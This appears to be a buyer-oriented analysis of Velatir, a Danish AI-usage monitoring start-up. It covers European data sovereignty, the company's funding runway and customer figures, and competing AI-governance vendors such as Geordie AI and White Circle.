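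The main concern with **login** is availability. Customers can sign in through Microsoft's directory service, which many already use. Microsoft would not see their prompts, but if the account stopped working, reviewers could not reach the dashboard. Velatir's quickstart guide doesn't say who handles passwords for customers that sign up directly. An emergency administrator account that does not depend on Microsoft would help, if Velatir offers one.

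Software updates for the browser extension come through American organisations. According to Velatir's deployment guide, its Windows installer doesn't include the extension but configures Chrome, Edge and Firefox to download it from the stores run by Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. The stores don't receive the prompts, but any of them could delay an update or remove the extension. Velatir could hardly avoid this, because the browsers are American. The desktop client updates through Velatir's own system, and the documentation doesn't specify who hosts it.

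The documentation site is another small exception. At least its older version ran on Mintlify, an American service, and included an AI assistant. The site has no access to traces, but customers should not paste real ones into the assistant when they ask for help.

### When an employee uses an American chatbot

Suppose the accountant from the earlier example pastes a customer list into ChatGPT, and Velatir's servers and evaluating model are all European. If Velatir's agents block the prompt, the list stays in Europe. If they allow it, the list goes to OpenAI, just as it would without Velatir. The record of the event is in Europe, but OpenAI, which is fully subject to the CLOUD Act, has the list.

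The choice between observing and blocking therefore affects American exposure far more than the choice of host. In the earlier worked example, all 100 of the day's sensitive prompts go out if the agent is an Observer, and 10 go out if it is an Enforcer. Neither number would change if Velatir moved its server from a Danish data centre to an American-owned one.

The desktop client may block a prompt too late to stop it from leaving. Every application on the client's published list comes from Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub, Anthropic or OpenAI, so when the client records an interaction, an American company is normally handling the prompt too.

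European hosting still has some value. A chatbot provider sees only what people type into its own service, whereas Velatir can see what they type into all of them. It also records which department they work in and which prompts the agents classified as sensitive. That combined record would be more useful to an investigator or a competitor than any one provider's data. Keeping it with a European company avoids giving a second American supplier more information than the first one has.

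A company that wants more protection has to change which AI tools its staff use. The extension's list of supported services includes Mistral, a French AI company, and Gatekeeper can filter services by country of origin. That filter suits this purpose better than one for data location, which could let through an American chatbot that stores its European customers' data in the EU. US authorities could still obtain that data with a warrant.

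Using an American AI service is generally legal. Under the GDPR, a company may transfer personal data if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate, or if the company has safeguards such as the Commission's standard contract clauses and has assessed the risks. Orrick advises preparing the clauses even where an adequacy decision exists, because the EU's Court of Justice has struck down two such decisions for the United States. Companies have usually made no such preparations for employees' personal accounts. Velatir helps most with foreign access by finding those accounts so the company can replace or block them, which does not require a European host.

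### EU rules and the technology sovereignty package

No EU law generally requires private companies to use European clouds or keep their data on European servers. Some sectors have stricter rules. EU countries may require health data to stay in the EU or in countries whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate. Under DORA, technology suppliers must tell banks before changing where they process data. French public bodies that need a SecNumCloud-certified cloud must use a provider that has its head office in the EU and is immune to foreign governments' requests for data. Germany's equivalent for federal agencies, C5, requires openness about such requests but does not exclude foreign providers.

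The Commission wants to go further with a technology sovereignty package that would include a Cloud and AI Development Act and a revision of the EU's law on computer chips. The Next Web wrote in August 2026 that the EU had spent the past year drafting it. EU laws of this size usually take well over a year to pass after the Commission proposes them, so a private buyer in December 2026 should plan on the basis of existing rules. Companies that sell to public authorities have more reason to follow the package, because preferences for European suppliers are most likely to appear first in public purchasing.

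The Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 sets eight objectives for clouds that EU institutions buy. For each objective, a service receives a level from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full EU control with no critical dependence on suppliers outside the EU). Buyers can set minimum levels and compare offers using a weighted score, in which supply chain counts most, at 20 per cent. The framework was not written for monitoring software, and nobody appears to have assessed Velatir under it, but it makes a good checklist.

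| Objective | Public information about Velatir | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Danish company with Nordic funds among its investors | Who holds the shares, and could a foreign buyer take over? |
| Legal | Under EU and Danish law | Do Velatir or its host operate in the US? |
| Data and AI | Says data stays in the EU | Which model evaluates prompts, and where? |
| Operational | Says support staff need the customer's permission to see an account | Where do they work, and could Velatir change hosts quickly? |
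| Supply chain | Says its infrastructure is European-owned; American stores deliver the extension | Who are the host and the sub-processors? |
| Technology | Offers self-hosting; the extension's code is not open source | Could a customer keep running it without Velatir? |
| Security | Holds an ISO 27001 security certificate, according to FinTech Global | Which systems does the certificate cover? |
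| Environmental | Nothing in its documentation | How much energy do the data centres use? |

If the August claim is accurate, Velatir would probably score well on the strategic and legal objectives. The missing names make it impossible to assign a level for data or supply chain, which together account for 30 per cent of the score. The browser extension could hardly reach the top level for supply chain, whoever hosts the server, because it needs an American browser.

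Even a high score might not win a contract. Orrick points out that the framework defines its objectives loosely, that the required levels can vary between purchases, and that price and performance will probably decide most contracts.

### The hyperscalers' European clouds

According to Orrick, American companies hold more than 70 per cent of the EU cloud market. They have responded to the demand for sovereignty by offering separate European services. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. AWS lists infrastructure companies in dozens of countries for its ordinary cloud, and support staff in places such as India, South Africa and the United States. For the sovereign cloud, it lists one German infrastructure company and support from France, Germany, Ireland and Italy. Support staff see customer data only if the customer shares it.

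The list still includes the American companies Twilio, Inc. and TeleSign Corporation, which customers may use when they send text messages through the sovereign cloud. AWS warns that these suppliers may route messages through other companies around the world. Customers can avoid this by not using the messaging functions, but the cloud's parent company would still be American. Amazon says it designed its systems so that its own operators cannot read customers' data, and that since it began reporting such disclosures in 2020, it has not given the US government any business or public-sector customer's content stored outside the United States.

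If Amazon cannot read the data, an order to disclose it may produce nothing useful, and a risk that has not materialised in several years is probably small for an ordinary company. But it could still materialise, and the design does not protect a customer if the US government orders Amazon to stop serving it. Møller's remark about European labels describes the ownership fairly but understates the technical and organisational changes.

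Some hyperscalers have gone further and given up control of the operating company. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, sells cloud services built on Google's technology and has obtained the SecNumCloud certificate. A US court would find it much harder to obtain its data through Google. The service still depends on Google for new software, so a long break in relations could leave it with an ageing system.

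Orrick, which advises companies on these rules, prefers to define digital sovereignty as compliance with EU law rather than European ownership. It cites Germany's federal cybersecurity office, which says relying only on local clouds is often "simply not possible". That argument is persuasive for large AI models and specialised computing, but weaker for a product like Velatir, which mainly has to receive text, check it and store short records. European hosts can do all of that.

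A Danish company that already keeps its email and documents with Microsoft and lets staff use ChatGPT has reason to prefer Velatir over an otherwise equal product because it is European-owned, but probably not to accept weaker detection. European ownership matters more to a hospital, a defence supplier or a company that has moved its staff to European AI services, since Velatir might otherwise be its only American-controlled supplier. Those customers have the most reason to insist on knowing who hosts Velatir and which model does the evaluating before they sign.

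## Judging whether the business can last

A customer that routes payments or mailings through Velatir's approval steps needs the company to still be operating in two or three years. Velatir has published no sales figures, so the most detailed ones come from Arab Founders. It reports that Velatir went from no customers in January 2026 to 80 in six European countries in August, with close to $1 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) and 30 employees.

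### Where the figures come from

Arab Founders' numbers probably come from an interview that Velatir's chief executive gave to Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. FinTech Global relied on Sifted, and both its article and Arab Founders' mention the plan for a Stockholm office in October and the chief executive's remark that AI has made things more complicated for companies. If so, the figures are Velatir's own and unaudited.

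The Hub lists 32 employees and six markets, which fits, but start-ups usually supply the details in such profiles themselves. Helen Agering, a partner at Spintop Ventures, praised Velatir's "exceptional execution and traction" in a statement to Vestbee. Spintop presumably looked at the sales figures before it invested, but it also benefits if others think well of the company.

It is a little odd that the count starts at zero customers, because Velatir had offered its approval software since May 2025. Either almost nobody paid for that software, or the count begins with the launch of the broader platform. Both explanations are consistent with the lifetime revenue limit for EIFO's state loan.

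### What customers pay

Revenue of just under $1 million from 80 customers works out to slightly less than $12,500 a year per customer. At an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro, that is at most about €10,900 a year, or €900 a month.

This is far above Velatir's older list prices. ColdIQ's *Velatir Review*, an entry in a marketing firm's software directory, lists €6 a month per workspace for 50 approval tasks and €98 a month for 2,000 tasks and the browser extension, while large customers negotiated their own price. The average customer now pays about nine times the €98 plan's yearly price of €1,176. Prices may have risen, or most of the revenue may come from large contracts.

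The second possibility would make Velatir more fragile. Suppose 70 customers paid €1,176 a year. The other ten would then pay about €79,000 each, and losing one of them would remove 9 per cent of revenue. The real distribution is unknown, but contracts must vary a lot if the platform suits organisations of five to 20,000 people, as Arab Founders writes. A prospective customer can ask Velatir what share of revenue comes from its five largest accounts.

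Annual recurring revenue also differs from money received. If subscriptions grew evenly from nothing to $1 million a year over seven months, Velatir earned only about $290,000 in that time. If most customers signed for a year, the first renewals are due in January 2027. Until then, the figures can show that Velatir sells well, but not that customers want to keep the product. The renewal rate in the first half of 2027 will be more informative than another count of new customers.

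### How long the money lasts

Velatir has published no costs, so the table uses an assumed cost of €100,000 a year per employee, including pay, offices, servers and marketing. It uses €0.87 million for current yearly revenue and 55 people for the company's planned staff at the end of 2026, nearly double the current number.

| Staff | Yearly cost | €5m lasts, with no revenue | With revenue at €0.87m | With revenue at €1.74m |
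|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | €3.0m | 20 months | 28 months | 48 months |
| 55 | €5.5m | 11 months | 13 months | 16 months |

Hiring matters much more than revenue at this size. Doubling revenue overnight would give a company of 55 people only three more months.

In practice, both staff and sales change gradually. If Velatir hired evenly from September to December 2026, then stopped at 55 people, and its revenue didn't grow, €5 million would last about 14 months, until the end of October 2027. If it kept adding about €124,000 in yearly subscription revenue each month, its pace between January and August, the money would last about 19 months, until spring 2028.

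The second estimate depends heavily on the assumed cost per employee. At €120,000, the money would run out in October 2027 despite the growth. At €80,000, Velatir would break even around the start of 2029 with more than €1 million left. The lower figure is possible for the existing staff, because Odense is cheaper than Copenhagen or Stockholm, but it looks too low for salespeople in Paris.

These sums leave out any money left from the February round. The state loan hardly affects them, since Velatir would not have to make repayments for three years.

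With 55 employees at €100,000 each, Velatir would need €5.5 million in yearly revenue to cover its costs. That would take about 500 customers at the current average, six times as many as in August, or fewer, much bigger ones. The company will therefore most likely look for new investors in 2027, which is normal for a start-up at this stage and doesn't mean it is in trouble. But if growth stalls, Velatir could run out of money before a one-year contract signed in December 2026 ends. Velatir could also stop hiring. With 30 people and the same revenue, its money would last more than two years.

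### An office every quarter

Velatir's published plans suggest that it will spend on expansion. According to FinTech Global, the company intended to open an office in Stockholm on 1 October 2026 and then one every quarter until the end of 2027, which would make five. Paris is the likely second location because French customers have shown interest. Arab Founders also lists the Netherlands and the rest of the Nordic region in the expansion plans. The Next Web reports that Velatir wants to become the fastest-growing AI company in Europe.

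There seems to be no public confirmation that the Stockholm office opened on time, although a small company could open one without announcing it. Velatir's profile on The Hub lists one vacancy, for a marketing manager in Odense. That is very little for a company that planned to hire about 25 people in four months, but Velatir may advertise other jobs elsewhere.

Under the same assumption, a new office with three salespeople would cost about €300,000 a year and would have to bring in 28 customers at the average price to cover that. Velatir won about 11 customers a month across all its markets in its first seven months, so one office could reach that target. Reaching it in five countries at once is harder, and opening an office each quarter leaves little time to learn from Stockholm before opening in Paris. Velatir may be wise to leave Germany off its list of named countries, because works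 councils there can delay a purchase.

### Rivals and their money

Velatir's closest well-funded rival is probably Geordie AI in London. Kahn (2026), in *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*, reports that veterans of the security companies Darktrace and Snyk founded Geordie in early 2025 and have raised $36.5 million in total. Filings with the British company register imply a value of about $180 million. Geordie had 37 employees in May 2026 and expected about 50 within three months. It is similar in size to Velatir but has roughly five times the funding.

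Geordie's software looks for AI agents on laptops, in cloud services and in a company's own code. It then maps which tools and data each agent can reach and flags risks. Another module, Beam, restricts what an agent does by changing the information it works from. Geordie had about 30 customers, fewer than Velatir reports, but some are large. At the financial data company AlphaSense, it covers "tens of thousands of agents".

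Other European start-ups sell parts of the same thing.

| Company | Money raised | Main product | Overlap with Velatir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velatir, Odense | About €6.3m | Monitoring and control of staff's AI use, approval of AI actions | |
| Geordie AI, London | $36.5m | Finding and controlling AI agents | Discovery, monitoring, blocking |
| White Circle, Paris | $11m | Checks on what goes into and comes out of AI models | Assessment against company rules |
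| Orq.ai, Amsterdam | €7.3m | Building and running AI agents | Control of a company's own AI systems |

White Circle's software sits between a company's users and its AI models and checks each input and output against the company's policies, according to Fortune's *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026). Velatir's agents do something similar with a trace. White Circle's investors include OpenAI's head of developer experience and an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Anthropic. Orq.ai, a more distant competitor, has a platform for large organisations that want to turn AI trials into working systems, according to Mitchell's *Orq.ai raises EUR €5m to scale enterprise AI agents* (2025). Orq.ai competes more with Velatir's developer kits than with its browser extension.

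A fifth company, nexos.ai, raised €30 million in 2025. The founders of the Lithuanian security company Nord Security started it. Its platform gives staff controlled access to many AI models in one place. If all staff use such a platform, their employer has less need to watch what they do elsewhere.

Geordie overlaps with Velatir more than its publicity about agents suggests. In its AWS Marketplace listing, Geordie asks customers to install a browser extension across the organisation and sensors on their devices. Customers can choose hosting in the United States or the EU. Like Velatir, Geordie holds an ISO 27001 certificate. It also has a SOC 2 Type II report, for which an outside auditor tests a supplier's security controls over several months.

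Smaller companies may choose between Velatir and Geordie on price. Geordie charges for each AI agent it discovers, with discounts for large numbers. When the biotechnology company Owkin installed Geordie, it found about three times as many agents as it had known about, according to Kahn. A buyer that budgeted from its own list of agents could therefore be charged more than it expected. Charging by agent could be cheap for an office whose staff mostly type into chatbots. Velatir's current prices are not public, so a buyer would need quotes from both companies for the same number of people and agents to compare them.

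### Why an independent layer might be worth paying for

Henry Comfort, Geordie's chief executive, argues that companies need a view of their AI agents that is independent of the agents' suppliers, and compares Geordie's role to "being the Switzerland of the future". Most large companies use several AI suppliers, and each supplier's controls work best on its own products. Comfort says many suppliers are also making it harder to connect their agents to other companies' data and tools.

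Comfort sells such a layer, but Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology purchases, has reached a similar view. The title of a Gartner report from May 2026 calls Agent 365, Microsoft's product for overseeing AI agents, strong for Microsoft's own agents and adds that users "still need platform-agnostic governance and security". Geordie lists the report among its news and had good reason to publicise it, since the report names Geordie as a representative vendor. The conclusion is still plausible, because a company that uses Copilot for documents, Claude for programming and ChatGPT for marketing would otherwise have to compare three sets of records by hand.

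Owkin's experience is some evidence that the problem exists. Its security staff presumably knew their systems well, yet they greatly underestimated the number of agents. Geordie also says that a trial let Owkin reduce a risk worth $12 million to $13 million. That figure is much weaker evidence, because Owkin calculated it with its own method and it estimates losses that might have happened.

Finding forgotten tools does not by itself justify a permanent subscription, because the first scan reveals the most and a company could buy one month, clean up and leave. Velatir seems to be relying on cost control to keep customers. According to FinTech Global, its dashboard separates free from paid AI use, so a company can see where its costs come from and cancel overlapping subscriptions. Customers are more likely to renew if the tool finds savings every year.

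The savings don't have to be large. Langdock, a German company, sells an AI workspace for €20 to €25 per user a month, according to Sacra's *$25M/year Glean for the EU*. At that price, a customer paying Velatir's average of €10,900 a year would recover the cost by cancelling 36 to 45 unused licences. A company with 500 employees might well have that many, but one with 50 would not.

Langdock is also the best evidence that European companies will pay for control over AI. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Langdock's revenue at $25 million a year and traces its growth to employers that had switched off tools such as ChatGPT because the tools lacked data processing agreements, storage in the EU or audit controls. But Langdock's product includes the AI itself, with a choice of more than 40 models, whereas Velatir sells oversight of AI that its customers already buy. Customers can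 therefore cut Velatir more easily when budgets are tight.

### Why existing suppliers may be enough

Comfort told Kahn that the main threat to Geordie is that incumbents "use their distribution advantage to great effect". Velatir faces the same threat with less money. Most European offices already have a contract with Microsoft, run its software and have IT staff who know its products. If the monitoring tool Microsoft includes is good enough, they have little reason to buy a better one.

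Microsoft's existing tools cover much of what Velatir sells. Microsoft Purview can warn or stop employees when they paste sensitive data into an outside AI site on a managed computer, and Microsoft Defender for Cloud Apps can list the AI services that staff use. These functions generally come with Microsoft's more expensive licences. A medium-sized company on a cheaper plan, Velatir's main target, may have to pay extra for them, so it needs to know what its licence includes before it can compare prices.

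Other large suppliers are doing the same for AI agents. Kahn mentions ServiceNow's AI Control Tower and the oversight features in Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. Neither will show an employer what staff do in their personal accounts with a competing supplier.

For approved business accounts, AI companies can supply better records than an outside monitoring tool can collect. Anthropic's Compliance API passes Claude Enterprise customers' conversations, files, project data and audit logs to other software, and Geordie has connected its product to it. Getting these records doesn't require decrypting traffic on a laptop, and an update to the Claude application is less likely to interrupt their collection. The API makes independent suppliers' work easier but also removes part of what they sell, because any competitor can connect to it. They also depend on Anthropic to keep offering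 it.

Velatir's desktop client looks especially vulnerable because the makers of the applications it supports already hold the data it captures. The browser extension has better prospects because it also covers small and unapproved AI services, whose makers will never send an employer a log. Even there, Velatir has to do noticeably better than Microsoft's tools, for example by recognising Danish personal data more accurately or by taking an afternoon to set up instead of a month. Testing both on the same invented prompts would show whether it does.

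### Being bought

Established security companies have often bought this kind of start-up rather than compete with it. In August and September 2025, SentinelOne agreed to buy Prompt Security, Cato Networks bought Aim Security, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, a Swiss company that protects AI applications from malicious prompts. Prompt Security and Aim monitored employees' use of AI tools, much as Velatir does.

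Each of these deals weakens the case for buying AI monitoring separately. The buyers wanted the technology as part of a wider security product, and customers of SentinelOne or Cato can now get it from a supplier they already have. Supporters of an independent layer can still cite the deals as proof that the technology has value, since large companies paid for it when they could have built their own.

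A sale is therefore a realistic outcome for Velatir, and probably a better one for its investors than years of competition with Microsoft. A larger owner could end customers' worries about Velatir's finances, but it might also raise prices, merge the product into its own or, if American, remove the European ownership that some customers chose Velatir for.

### Reducing the risk to a customer

The most useful protection is to avoid paying far in advance. A customer that pays quarterly can lose at most three months' fees if Velatir fails, about €2,700 at the average price. Paying a year ahead for a 10 per cent discount would save about €1,100 but put up to €9,800 at risk. Whether the discount is worth the risk depends on how likely Velatir is to fail within the year. On the estimates above, failure is unlikely for most of 2027, but the chance is not negligible towards the end.

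Customers can use Velatir's public accounts when deciding whether to renew later. Danish companies file accounts every year, and Velatir's for 2026 should appear around mid-2027 if its financial year follows the calendar. Small companies are allowed to leave out their revenue, but the accounts will still show the year's loss, the remaining equity and the average number of employees. A customer can then use the reported loss instead of the assumed €100,000 per employee.

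A customer's technical dependence on Velatir matters as much as Velatir's finances. A company that lost the browser extension would be unable to see its staff's AI use for a few weeks while it installed a replacement, but losing the approval service could stop payments or mailings immediately. Before using Velatir for such a process, the developer should block access to Velatir's server on a test network, see what the software does, and write down how a person can approve the action by hand.
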